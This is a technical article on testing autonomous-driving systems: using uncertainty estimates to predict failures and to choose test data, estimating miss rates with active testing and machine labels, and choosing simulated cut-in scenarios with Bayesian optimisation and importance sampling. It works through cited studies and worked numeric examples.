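There is less evidence on how much uncertainty estimates improve driving. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) generates many possible paths for the same scene and uses their spread as a measure of uncertainty. A simple rule based on that spread raised the driving score by 1.7% in the CARLA simulator. *UnsDrive* (2026) reports consistent gains over other planners in simulated mines, but it combines uncertainty with a new way of generating paths, so the gains can't be attributed to uncertainty alone.

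### Does uncertainty predict driving failures?

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested whether a driving model's uncertainty rises before the car leaves the road. The study used DAVE-2, a small Nvidia network that turns camera images into steering commands, in a simulator at a constant 30 mph. The data contained 265 failures in extreme weather, in milder rain, fog and snow, and on sunny roads with deliberately faulty networks.

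The alarm threshold was set to give a chosen false alarm rate, using a distribution fitted to the highest uncertainty in each one-second window of normal sunny driving. An alarm counted as correct if it came in the window one, two or three seconds before a failure. The table shows averages over all three windows and all three sets of failures. SelfOracle, an older method, measures how badly a second network reconstructs the camera image.

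| Method | Failures predicted | Alarms that were correct | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 94% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 94% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 12.8 ms |

The small ensemble is the most practical choice, though it would need much more computation with a larger network. In extreme weather, only 42% of the alarms from the ensemble of five were correct, so the abstract's claim that ensembles found most failures "without any false alarms" isn't true in that case.

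Earlier warnings were less reliable. The ensemble of five predicted all failures one second ahead, but only 84% three seconds ahead, and 70% in the milder weather. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that three seconds are enough to prevent a failure at this speed.

False alarms would also be a bigger problem on the road, where failures are rare. The ensembles' threshold allows an alarm in one of every 1,000 normal one-second windows, or 3.6 false alarms per hour. A car that fails once in 1,000 hours would have about 3,600 false alarms for every real failure.

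The experiment may also be weaker evidence than it seems that a network's uncertainty can predict its own failures. The recorded failures came from earlier studies, while Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for their uncertainty estimates and kept only those that drove reliably. In the tests with faulty networks, the ensemble's uncertainty apparently rose because another network had steered the car into an unusual position. That could make the ensemble a useful monitor, but it doesn't show that the faulty network's own uncertainty would have risen.

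### Unfamiliar places and objects

Weather absent from a network's training data is one example of out-of-distribution input. To test a detector for such inputs, researchers measure how often an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

The same idea applies to whole driving domains, such as a city or a climate. *Sensormodellierung im Rahmen der Umfelderkennung autonomer Fahrzeuge*, BayWISS's page for a Bavarian doctoral project, lists a 2025 conference paper by Roth, Ulreich and Ebert that applies SNGP to end-to-end vehicle control for this purpose. The project's goal is to use uncertainty both to find weaknesses during testing and to let the vehicle detect its own limits.

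*RoCA* (2025) also adds a Gaussian process to end-to-end driving. It models the paths of the car and other road users together. The researchers tested it on nuScenes, which was recorded in Boston, where traffic keeps right, and Singapore, where it keeps left. In the paper's turning scenes, RoCA stays close to the human driver's path, while an existing planner, SparseDrive, leaves the drivable area. RoCA also reports fewer collisions and smaller path errors overall. These results measure the quality of the plans. To establish domain awareness, testers would also have to show that the uncertainty rises in the unfamiliar city, and most where the plans are worst.

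Out-of-distribution segmentation marks the pixels of individual unknown objects, such as a lost tyre. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) reviews such methods on two benchmarks of road obstacles. But whether an input is unfamiliar doesn't determine whether the model gets it wrong. A detector may find a pedestrian in the first snow it encounters and miss another on an ordinary evening.

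### Five detectors and a stop sign

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US standards institute NIST studied disagreement between five object detectors in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. The detectors had different designs but were all trained on the same public image collection. The researchers ran them while a simulated car approached a stop sign at 30 mph. On a dry road, the car needs 25.55 metres to stop. The test required the average score to reach at least 0.75 before the car was that close to the sign, and to stay at or above 0.75 afterwards.

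The first set of 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. A second set of 1,056 added harsher weather and altered signs. Fog and a low sun degraded performance the most. In clear weather, a parked ambulance partly hiding the sign kept the average score near zero at the stopping distance, and the score passed 0.75 only within 13.55 metres. By then the car was 12 metres, or 0.9 seconds, past the point where it needed to start braking.

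The spread was usually wide in such cases, which gave a warning, but the exceptions are more worrying. When the researchers changed the sign's colour, contrast and texture, the average fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 as the car approached, and the spread narrowed. On a real road at 25 mph, with a person partly blocking the sign, all five detectors missed it at the stopping distance of about 19 metres, with an average of about 0.00 and almost no spread. The detectors did not reach 0.75 until the car was about 13 metres from the sign.

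Part of this agreement comes from the calculation. Vassilev and colleagues set every score below 0.20 to zero, so scores of 0.03, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.19 would all become zero. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, their maximum spread also shrinks as their average approaches either end. At an average of 0.02, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.14. A narrow spread around zero is therefore weak evidence that the sign is absent, and testers should keep the raw scores.

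The study shows that the detectors sometimes agree on a miss, but not how common such misses are. It describes selected cases and doesn't report how often the detectors agreed on one. It covers one type of object, and the real-world part consists of two approaches with a human driver.

### Confident errors

A model makes a confident error when it is wrong and its uncertainty is low. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) notes that segmentation models often make such errors on unknown objects. Known objects can also cause them. If labellers repeatedly overlooked people in dark coats, every model in an ensemble learns to treat those people as background, and adding more models only makes the agreement look stronger. Distance-aware methods also fail if the network represents a dark coat almost exactly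 as it represents a hedge, because a person wearing one then lies close to the training data.

Lowering the alarm threshold doesn't help if the uncertainty values for these missed pedestrians are distributed like those for images of empty road. A threshold low enough to catch half of the misses would also flag half of the empty-road images. As with near misses, telling the two apart requires human labels or a reference sensor.

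A good uncertainty estimate doesn't shorten the test for confident errors, which are errors the model makes while reporting low uncertainty. Showing with 95% confidence that they occur in at most one in 10,000 crossings still takes about 30,000 independent crossings with reference data and no confident errors.

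## Using uncertainty to choose test data and refine requirements

Test vehicles record far more driving than anyone can label. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and colleagues, 2020), a study with Hyundai, estimates the cost of the most detailed labelling, in which people mark what every area of an image shows. At Google Cloud's public rates, with three people labelling each image, one second of video costs roughly 300 to 600 US dollars. Developers therefore label only a small part of their recordings, and uncertainty estimates can help them choose which part.

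Which images are best to label depends on what the labels are for. An engineer repairing a detector needs to find as many errors as possible for the money. A tester comparing the detector's miss rate with a limit needs an accurate estimate, which a collection of the hardest images doesn't provide. For training, *Learnability-Driven Submodular Optimization for Active Roadside 3D Detection* (2026), which studies roadside cameras, concludes that images should be chosen for what a model can learn from them and not for the model's uncertainty.

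### Ranking recordings to find errors

To find errors, testers run the model on all the unlabelled images, give each image a score, and send the highest-scoring ones to the labellers. The simplest scores use only the class probabilities p. *DeepGini* (2019) proposed this one:

score = 1 − Σ p²

Outputs of 50% and 50% score 0.5, while 98% and 2% score 0.04. Either entropy or one minus the highest probability can be used instead, and with two classes all three scores rank the images in the same order.

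Surprise scores measure how much the network's internal values for an image differ from those for the training images. Kim and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single internal value is the number of standard deviations from the training average. Diversity scores measure how much the images in a selection differ from one another. This matters for video because a bicycle stand that makes detections uncertain for 20 seconds produces 200 uncertain frames at ten frames per second, and labelling all of them reveals little more than labelling one.

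Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, compared 39 rankings on three image datasets and one text dataset, training 100 networks per dataset. They scored each ranking by taking the average position of the errors as a fraction of the list's length and subtracting it from one. A random order scores about 50%. The table shows some of their results for handwritten digits and small photographs.

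| Ranking | Digits | Photographs | Time for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 98.2% | 70.8% | 1 s |
| DeepGini | 98.2% | 70.9% | 1 s |
| Entropy | 98.2% | 71.0% | 1 s |
| Surprise (distance-based) | 92.5% | 61.2% | 1,060 s |
| Neuron coverage | 38.6% | 48.6% | 11 s |

Neuron coverage, which favours images that activate many of the network's neurons, did worse than a random order here. The columns aren't comparable, because a perfect ranking scores 1 − e/2, where e is the share of images the network gets wrong. If it gets 20% wrong, the highest possible score is 90%.

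In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 22 existing rankings on six datasets, each in a clean, a corrupted and an attacked version. Recent, more elaborate methods designed for choosing test data had no consistent advantage over simple scores. Li and colleagues' own method, which combines ambiguity between two classes with distance from the training examples of the predicted class, had the best result in 14 of the 18 settings. On clean photographs its gain over entropy was small, from 77.8% to 78.8%.

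The gain was larger on attacked images, which are deliberately altered slightly to cause errors. On three of the four image datasets, DeepGini scored between 49.6% and 51.6%, no better than chance. Weiss and Tonella had avoided such images, expecting them to favour DeepGini because an attack that makes the smallest possible change leaves the network uncertain. DeepGini probably did badly here because Li and colleagues included stronger attacks, which produce confident errors. Deliberate attacks are presumably rare in traffic, but any other cause of confident errors would make these rankings fail in the same way.

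### Rankings on driving data

None of those datasets contains driving data. Kim and colleagues used real road images from fisheye cameras and a Hyundai network that assigns every pixel to a class, such as lane marking or vehicle. Surprise correlated with the network's performance, so they could skip labelling the least surprising images, which saved up to 50% of the labelling cost with negligible inaccuracy in the evaluation. But the evaluation score is an average over many pixels, so a small inaccuracy in it is weak evidence about rare misses. If the network overlooked a pedestrian in one of every 1,000 skipped images, the score would hardly change.

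*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 test selection methods on digits, film reviews, Android apps and steering data from the online school Udacity. Five of the methods, including DeepGini and entropy, need class probabilities, so they don't work for a network that outputs only a steering angle. Across the datasets, methods that encourage diversity estimated performance more accurately than methods designed to estimate it.

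That result is useful for small budgets, but a diverse selection contains more unusual scenes than ordinary traffic does, so its error rate may differ from the true one. Zhang and colleagues labelled at most 200 inputs. If the true error rate is 3%, the estimate from a random sample of 200 is typically off by 1.2 percentage points, and a slightly biased selection can easily be more accurate. With 20,000 labels, the random sample's typical error shrinks to 0.12 points, but the diverse selection is still biased.

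Testers can also look for failures by comparing two models. *Label-Free Model Failure Detection for Lidar-based Point Cloud Segmentation* (2024) trains two models to recognise moving objects in lidar data, one with human labels and one without, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of failure. As with an ensemble, this method misses failures where both models make the same mistake.

### Estimating the error rate from chosen frames

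Suppose, as an invented example, that a pool holds 100,000 frames, each from a different crossing so that they count as independent. The detector is uncertain in 10,000 frames and misses a pedestrian in 20% of them, or 2,000. It is confident in the other 90,000 and misses a pedestrian in 0.1% of them, or 90. Its true miss rate in the pool is therefore 2.09%. Testers who label 1,000 of the uncertain frames find about 200 misses. If they report that 20% as the detector's overall miss rate, their estimate is almost ten times too high.

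Active testing, which Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Active Testing*, corrects this bias. Testers draw frames at random but give some a higher chance than others, and then weight each result according to that chance. With N frames in the pool and M labels, the estimated miss rate is:

R = (1/M) × Σ v_m ℓ_m

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1]

Here ℓ_m is 1 if the detector missed the pedestrian in the m-th labelled frame and 0 otherwise. The proposal distribution q gives the probability of choosing each remaining frame, and q_m is its value for the frame drawn. While testers have labelled only a small part of the pool, the weight is close to 1/(N q_m), so a frame that was five times as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling gets a weight of about one fifth.

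Let the testers take half their draws from the uncertain frames and half from the confident ones. The uncertain frames then have a weight of about 0.2 and the confident ones about 1.8. Among 1,000 labels, the testers expect 100 misses in uncertain frames and 0.5 in confident ones:

R = (100 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.8)/1,000 = 2.09%

The estimate is typically off by 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.45 for 1,000 frames chosen at random. Random selection would need about 4,000 labels to be as accurate. Kossen and colleagues also found that active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection on simpler image datasets, and about half as many on a harder dataset with 100 classes.

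They also show that the most efficient proposal makes each frame's chance of being chosen proportional to its expected loss, which in this example is the probability of a miss. A miss counts the same whether it comes from a blurred image or a gap in the training data. This is why mutual information, the epistemic part of an ensemble's uncertainty, did worse in their test than the total uncertainty, although it is popular for choosing training images.

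Active testing estimates the miss rate in the pool, so the weights don't correct an unrepresentative mix of traffic. The estimate also can't be more accurate than one made by labelling the whole pool. If the pool contains only ten misses, the true miss rate on the road is uncertain by about a third, however testers choose the frames.

### Confident errors and the random share

The weights remove the bias only if every frame has some chance of selection, and in practice that chance must not be tiny. Suppose the detector also fails to recognise dark coats, so that it confidently misses 900 pedestrians instead of 90 and the true miss rate rises to 2.9%. Suppose also that the testers trust the uncertainty score too much and give the confident frames only 0.1% of the draws.

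In 99% of such tests, the sample contains no confident miss and the estimate is near 2.0%. Its calculated standard error is only 0.13 points, so the testers would wrongly rule out the true value. In the other 1%, a single confident miss has a weight of about 900 and adds 90 percentage points to the estimate. The average over many tests is still correct, but nobody repeats the test often enough to benefit from that.

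Kossen and colleagues found such frames in real image data. The network's own uncertainty underestimated the loss on some confident errors by orders of magnitude, whereas an ensemble avoided most of these underestimates. For one network trained on 250 images of clothing, choosing test images by its own uncertainty was less accurate than choosing them at random. Choosing them with a random forest, a simpler kind of model, worked best, which the researchers attribute to the forest making different mistakes from the network under test.

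Testers can protect the estimate by spending a share ε of the budget on frames chosen purely at random:

q = (1 − ε) × q_score + ε/N

This limits the weights to about 1/ε. The table shows the effect for the detector that misses dark coats, again with 1,000 labels.

| Random share ε | Largest weight | Confident misses expected | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 0.01 | 9 points |
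| 5% | 20 | 0.5 | 1.3 points |
| 20% | 5 | 1.8 | 0.68 points |
| 50% | 2 | 4.5 | 0.46 points |
| 100% | 1 | 9 | 0.53 points |

Choosing 5% of frames at random prevents the worst results but is still less accurate than choosing every frame at random. Choosing half at random is more accurate than either extreme. In the original pool, where only 90 misses were confident, choosing half at random gives a typical error of 0.22 points, so the protection doesn't reduce accuracy there. Testers don't know beforehand which kind of detector they have, which is a good reason to make the random share large.

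Kossen and colleagues set a minimum selection probability for every image. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) select a small share of images at random and derive an upper bound on the variance of the estimate. If the smallest selection probability is β/N, the bound is proportional to 1/β, so halving the minimum probability doubles the bound.

Testers can also use the randomly chosen frames to put an upper bound on the rate of confident errors. If 500 such frames contain no confident miss, the testers can say with 95% confidence that confident misses occur in at most 0.6% of frames.

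### Adding machine labels

A large model that is too slow for the car can label the whole pool overnight. It can also use later frames, in which a hidden pedestrian has come into view. Its labels contain errors, so testers can't simply substitute them for human ones. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of human labels to measure and correct the bias:

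estimate = miss rate by machine labels in the whole pool + average of (human result − machine result) in the human-labelled sample

For the detector that misses dark coats, suppose the machine labels give a miss rate of 2.4% for the whole pool. People label 1,000 random frames and find 29 misses, while the machine labels show 24 in the same frames. Adding the difference of 0.5 points to the pool's rate gives a corrected estimate of 2.9%. If the human and machine labels disagree on nine of the frames, the standard error of this estimate is 0.30 points, compared with 0.53 points from the human labels alone. Reaching 0.30 points with only human labels would take about 3,100 labeled frames.

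Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combine this correction with active testing. They subtract an adjustable multiple λ of the machine result from each human one and apply the usual weights:

R = (1/M) × Σ v_m [ℓ_m − λ(ℓ'_m − R')]

ℓ'_m is the result according to the machine label, and R' is its average over the pool. With λ = 0 this is ordinary active testing, and with λ = 1 and equal weights it is the simpler formula above. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate remains unbiased even if the machine labels are poor.

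The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between the weighted human estimate and the machine correction. At the best λ, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², so a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of it and a correlation of 0.5 removes 25%. If the estimate and the correction vary by similar amounts, λ = 1 helps only when ρ is above 0.5, and poor machine labels make the estimate worse. Their method also changes which frames people label, favouring those with the largest expected gap between the human result and the adjusted machine result. It outperformed existing methods on tables of numbers and on image classification, but they didn't test it on driving data.

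Without the correction, even good agreement between machine and human labels isn't enough when errors are rare. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which presents a driving model that explains its decisions, used a language model to grade automatically generated reasons and found 92% agreement with human graders. If machine labels were wrong for 8% of the frames in the invented pool, the wrong labels would outnumber the detector's misses almost three to one.

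Random errors in the machine labels only reduce how much human labelling is saved. But if the large model, like the detector, misses people in dark coats, the detector will be scored as correct in those frames, and the misses will show up only in the human-labelled sample. Some of the frames for human labelling therefore need to be chosen at random here too.

### From uncertain clusters to new requirements

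High uncertainty sometimes points to a fault in the specification. When many uncertain frames have something in common, such as heavy spray or people pushing bicycles, testers can group them by their features, label a sample from each group and find out why the detector struggles. The remedy depends on the cause:

| Uncertain frames | What the labels show | Change |
|---|---|---|
| People pushing bicycles | Labellers disagree about the class | Define the class in the requirement and relabel |
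| Heavy spray | Many misses, and people can't see the pedestrians either | Lower the permitted speed or exclude heavy spray from the ODD |
| Prams at dusk | Clear images, but separately trained networks disagree | Add training data and new test cases |
| Reflections on wet roads | The detector is uncertain but correct | Keep the ODD and recheck after each update |

Uncertainty alone would not justify any of these changes. If engineers excluded every condition with a high uncertainty score, they would also exclude the wet roads on which the detector works.

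Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that the members of such a group share a cause. They grouped a steering network's errors by image features, retrained it on 85% of the images in one group, and tested it on the rest. For three groups, accuracy rose by an average of 87% on the held-out images from the same group and by 19% on the other groups. They conclude that each group represents a distinct fault. But the images come from video, so some held-out images may be nearly identical to those used for retraining. Zhang and colleagues also grouped known errors, whereas testers who start from uncertainty don't yet know which frames contain errors.

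Narrowing the ODD lowers the measured miss rate by limiting the claim to fewer conditions. If 5,000 frames in the invented pool show heavy spray and contain 800 of the 2,900 misses, excluding them reduces the rate from 2.9% to 2.2%. On the road, the exclusion helps only if the car reliably recognises heavy spray and stops driving autonomously.

Testers also need new data to confirm an improvement. If the detector has a 3% miss rate in each of 20 weather conditions, and each is tested on 50 labelled frames, the worst condition will typically show about four misses, or 8%, by chance alone. Excluding that condition lowers the measured miss rate, although the detector is equally good in all 20.

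Clusters of uncertain cases reveal only the gaps in the specification or training data that make the model uncertain. Cases in the random share where the model misses someone despite low uncertainty can reveal other gaps. If several of these misses involve dark coats, the engineers can add a requirement for low-contrast clothing and stage new tests for it.

Practitioners in industry are also concerned about the quality of training data. Song, Nouri et al. (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, collected open questions about testing from practitioners at a car manufacturer. One question was how to test data quality throughout development, since the data now serve as the requirement. The practitioners' colleagues rated its importance and urgency at 3.6 out of 5.

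### The Ingolstadt programme

The German research programme Beyond Validation AI plans to make this feedback systematic. According to THI's *More safety for automated driving*, it began in January 2026 and is initially scheduled to last five years, with 6.1 million euros from the German Research Foundation. Eleven professorships are working on perception, traffic prediction, manoeuvre planning and validation.

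The validation group, led by Werner Huber, wants to use the uncertainties from the other three areas to improve the ODD and the requirements. It plans to maintain a test model, use software to generate relevant traffic scenarios from it, and manage all test cases through it. If engineers discovered a new condition, such as low-contrast clothing at dusk, they could in principle enter it once and generate the matching tests automatically. THI expects this approach to increase test coverage and make tests reusable, and says the car industry does not yet use it widely.

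These are research aims, and THI's descriptions report no measured reduction in test effort and no improved requirement. Published studies of test selection and active testing support parts of the plan, but most used ordinary image datasets, and they measured errors found or labels saved rather than improvements in requirements. To test whether uncertainty helps improve a specification, researchers could give one team recordings on which the model is uncertain and another team random recordings, allow both the same labelling time, and compare how many real gaps in the specification each team finds.

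## Choosing which scenarios to simulate

Recordings contain only the situations that test vehicles happened to encounter. Engineers can simulate any situation they can describe, so they have to decide which runs are worth the computing time.

Suppose an automated car is driving on a motorway when another car cuts into its lane. A logical scenario describes such a situation with a range for each parameter. Here the parameters are the gap between the cars when the lane change begins and their relative speed. In *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) let the gap vary from 0 to 90 metres and the other car be up to 20 m/s slower or 10 m/s faster. A concrete scenario fixes both values, for example a gap of 20 metres and a car that is 10 m/s slower.

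If the other car holds its speed and the automated car can only brake, the earlier braking-distance formula gives the smallest gap that avoids a collision, with the closing speed in place of the car's speed and no safety margin. With the same delay and dry road as before, the gap is 6 metres at a closing speed of 5 m/s, 15 metres at 10 m/s and 45 metres at 20 m/s. The real software may need more room because it detects the other car late or takes too long to choose between braking and changing lanes, and simulation is meant to show where that happens.

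### A hundred million random runs

The simplest method is to draw gaps and speeds as often as they occur in traffic, simulate each cut-in and count the failures. If each run fails with a small probability p, the number of runs needed for a relative standard error e is about:

n = 1/(p e²)

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with an error of 10% takes 1/(0.000001 × 0.1²), or 100 million, simulation runs. These runs would contain about 100 failures, and a count of 100 typically varies by 10, or 10%.

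*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that a random run of a truck simulation took 47 seconds on average, on a processor that costs $1.20 per hour. At that rate, 100 million runs would take one processor 150 years and cost about $1.6 million. A thousand processors could finish in eight weeks, but the runs would cover only one logical scenario and one software version.

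Engineers need far fewer runs to find failures than to estimate a failure rate. One failing run proves that the simulated system has a defect, however they chose that run. To estimate a failure rate, they also need to know how likely they were to choose each scenario and how often it occurs in traffic.

### Using a surrogate to choose the next run

A surrogate model is a cheap statistical model that predicts the result of an expensive test. A common choice is the Gaussian process, which SNGP uses to recognise unfamiliar images. Here it predicts the result of every untested scenario, with an uncertainty. It often measures the similarity of scenarios x and x' as:

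k(x, x') = σ² exp(−(x − x')²/(2ℓ²))

Here σ is how much the results typically vary and ℓ is the distance over which they stay similar. Let y be the results so far, m their assumed average, K the similarities among the tested scenarios, and k\* the similarities between the tested scenarios and an untested one. The prediction for the untested scenario is then:

mean = m + k\*ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m)

variance = σ² − k\*ᵀ K⁻¹ k\*

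As an invented example, let the closing speed always be 10 m/s, and let the engineers record how close the cars come. With a gap of 20 metres they come within 5 metres of each other, and with a gap of 40 metres within 15. For m = 10, σ = 6 and ℓ = 10 metres, the Gaussian process predicts:

| Gap | Closest distance | Standard deviation | Chance of less than 5 m | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
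| 10 m | 6.6 m | 4.8 m | 37% | 8% |
| 18 m | 4.8 m | 1.2 m | 55% | Under 0.01% |
| 30 m | 10.0 m | 3.6 m | 8% | 0.2% |
| 50 m | 13.4 m | 4.8 m | 4% | 0.2% |

The prediction for the 10-metre gap is too optimistic because a Gaussian process's predictions return to its assumed average away from the data. The large standard deviation is a sign of this.

An acquisition function uses these predictions to choose the next run. One such function, probability of improvement, picks the scenario most likely to give a worse result than any so far, which here means less than 5 metres. Of the four gaps, it picks 18 metres, where the engineers would learn almost nothing. If they require the result to be at least 3 metres worse, the probability falls to under 1% at 18 metres but is still 17% at 10 metres, so they run the more informative test at 10 metres.

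Another acquisition function, Thompson sampling, draws a random curve that fits the results so far and picks the scenario where that curve predicts the worst performance. It tests uncertain regions because some of the random curves predict poor performance there. After each run, the engineers update the Gaussian process and choose again, until they have used up their budget or new runs stop changing the result. Neither stopping rule shows that they have found every failure.

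### Finding the worst case or mapping the boundary

This procedure, called Bayesian optimisation, looks for the worst case, which may be useless to know in a cut-in. If a car appears 3 metres ahead at a closing speed of 20 m/s, no vehicle could brake in time, so the collision doesn't reveal a defect.

Engineers can instead look for the boundary between passing and failing. To find it, they choose the scenario whose outcome is hardest to predict, for example the one whose predicted closest distance is the fewest standard deviations from zero. In the table, that is also the 10-metre gap. If that run ends in a collision, engineers looking for the worst case next simulate smaller gaps, while those looking for the boundary simulate gaps between 10 and 20 metres.

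Halving the interval seven times locates the boundary to within 10 centimetres. Repeating this for 21 closing speeds takes about 150 runs and shows where the software needs a larger gap than braking physics requires. If the engineers also know how often each combination of gap and speed occurs, they can add up the frequencies on the failing side to get a failure rate. The method works only if there is a single boundary, because all 150 runs can miss a small cluster of failures among the passing scenarios.

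### Savings compared with a full grid

In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a closely related scenario, in which a car approaches a slower one on a two-lane highway and has to follow or overtake it. The planner could fail by leaving the road or by finding no valid path. They first ran all 1,331 combinations of 11 speeds for each car and 11 distances, then counted how many runs Bayesian optimisation needed to find both kinds of failure.

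The median number of runs needed to find each kind of failure was below 100, including 15 to start the surrogate. Thompson sampling found both kinds in all ten repetitions. Probability of improvement, with the car's sideways displacement as the measure of danger, missed one kind in five of ten repetitions because it kept testing close to the failures it had already found. With six parameters, the full grid had 19,800 runs, and Awasthi and colleagues report a reduction of two orders of magnitude.

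A full grid is a weak baseline because it maps the whole space, while the search stops at the first failure of each kind. The failures were also common. In the smaller grid, 52 and 56 of the 1,331 runs failed in the two ways, so choosing grid points at random would find both kinds after about 37 runs on average. In the larger grid, random selection would take about 28 runs, fewer than the 30 used to start the surrogate. The study therefore doesn't show that Bayesian optimisation beats random search. Rare failures would make the comparison more informative, because random search becomes impractical and a good measure of danger can guide the search towards them.

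The stopping rule also relied on the full grid. The search ended once it had found every kind of failure the grid had revealed, and a developer with a new system has no list of those failures to check against.

### Mixing cheap and expensive simulators

Engineers can also save effort by running some scenarios in a simple simulator that needs less computation. A simple simulator gives the planner the true positions of all road users and approximates the car's motion, while a detailed one generates sensor data and models the physics more fully. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to predict whether both simulators will produce the same pass or fail result for a scenario. If the classifier predicts with high confidence that they will, the scenario runs in the simple simulator, and otherwise in the detailed one. An evolutionary search generates the scenarios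 by keeping the most dangerous ones, combining their parameters and changing them slightly.

They compared this with using either simulator alone and with a surrogate that predicts the danger of a scenario directly. For the cut-in, a failure meant that the time to collision fell below half a second. The table gives averages over six searches of 2.5 hours each:

| Method | Scenarios tested | Failures confirmed in the expensive simulator |
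|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator only | 613 | 0 |
| Expensive simulator only | 320 | 129 |
| Surrogate | 825 | 88 |
| SimFusion | 305 | 177 |

Across the study's three scenarios, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the high-fidelity simulator alone and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate, while using 31% fewer high-fidelity runs than the high-fidelity simulator alone. In the cut-in scenario, it ran slightly fewer tests than the high-fidelity simulator alone but found more failures because a larger share of its tests failed.

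Most of SimFusion's gain seems to come from mixing the simulators, although Sorokin and colleagues attribute it to the classifier instead. In the highway scenario, SimFusion found only 22% more failures than a version that chose the simulator at random. That implies about 36 failures for random choice, compared with 44 for SimFusion and 16 for the compute-intensive simulator alone.

Training the classifier also takes time. The paired runs it needed for the emergency-braking scenario with a pedestrian took 7.4 hours. Spreading this time over six searches raises the time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds, which is still less than the 99 seconds with the surrogate. With only one search, the time per failure would be about 150 seconds, slightly more than the 142 seconds with the slow simulator alone.

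The low-fidelity simulator also misses failures. When the researchers reran a sample of the tests that had passed in it, 20% of the pedestrian tests and 16% of the highway tests failed in the high-fidelity simulator. A pass in the low-fidelity simulator is therefore weak evidence of safety. These results also don't show whether the high-fidelity simulator matches real driving.

### Importance sampling

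None of these searches gives a failure rate. SimFusion's cut-in tests failed 58% of the time because the search was looking for failures. Importance sampling also tests dangerous scenarios more often than they occur, but it uses known probabilities and corrects for them afterwards, as active testing does for recorded frames. If p(x) is the probability of a scenario in traffic and q(x) its probability in the test, the estimate from n runs is:

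failure rate = (1/n) × Σ w(x) F(x)

w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

F(x) is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that one cut-in in 10,000 is tight, with a gap just above the smallest avoidable one, and that the software fails in 1% of tight cut-ins and nowhere else. The true failure rate is then one in a million cut-ins. The engineers make 20,000 runs, half of them tight cut-ins and half drawn as in ordinary traffic. Tight cut-ins are about 5,000 times as common in the test as on the road, so each has a weight of about 0.0002. The engineers expect 100 failures:

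100 × 0.0002/20,000 = 0.000001

The relative standard error is 10%, the same as for 100 million random runs. At 47 seconds per run, the test takes 11 days on one processor.

The calculation depends on how often tight cut-ins occur. If they make up one in 5,000 cut-ins instead of the assumed one in 10,000, the true failure rate is twice the estimate, and more simulation won't reveal the error. To measure that frequency to within 10%, the engineers need about 100 tight cut-ins, or about a million recorded cut-ins in total. Importance sampling reduces the number of simulations needed but not the amount of traffic data.

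### A precise estimate that is six times too low

Suppose the software also has a fault at long range. When a much slower car cuts in 70 to 90 metres ahead, the software assigns it to the wrong lane half the time and doesn't brake. Such cut-ins make up one in 100,000, so they add five failures per million, bringing the true rate to six. The engineers don't suspect a fault there because the gap leaves plenty of room to brake.

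The 10,000 runs drawn from ordinary traffic contain only 0.05 long-range failures on average, and in 95% of such tests they contain none. Those tests give an estimate of one failure per million, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.2. The remaining tests usually overestimate the rate, at about 100 per million. As in active testing with too few random frames, only the average over many tests is correct.

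The 10,000 ordinary runs produced no failure outside the tight cut-ins, so the failure rate in other scenarios is at most 300 per million with 95% confidence. Anyone who claims a rate near one per million is therefore assuming that the software doesn't fail in those scenarios.

Like active testing, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, draw a fixed share of runs from the natural distribution as a safeguard. The rest come from scenarios in which a surrogate predicts failure, and the surrogate is updated with the results. They point out that this covers every failure with probability one, but that is true only in the limit of endless testing. If a tenth of the runs came from the natural distribution and the surrogate predicted no failures at long range, the first long-range failure would appear after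 2 million runs on average.

### Rare manoeuvres in ordinary traffic

A test that begins when another car starts to change lanes leaves out how the automated car got into that position. A cautious car may avoid many cut-ins by staying out of other drivers' blind spots. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore simulate whole stretches of traffic and make dangerous manoeuvres more frequent within them. They call this a naturalistic and adversarial driving environment.

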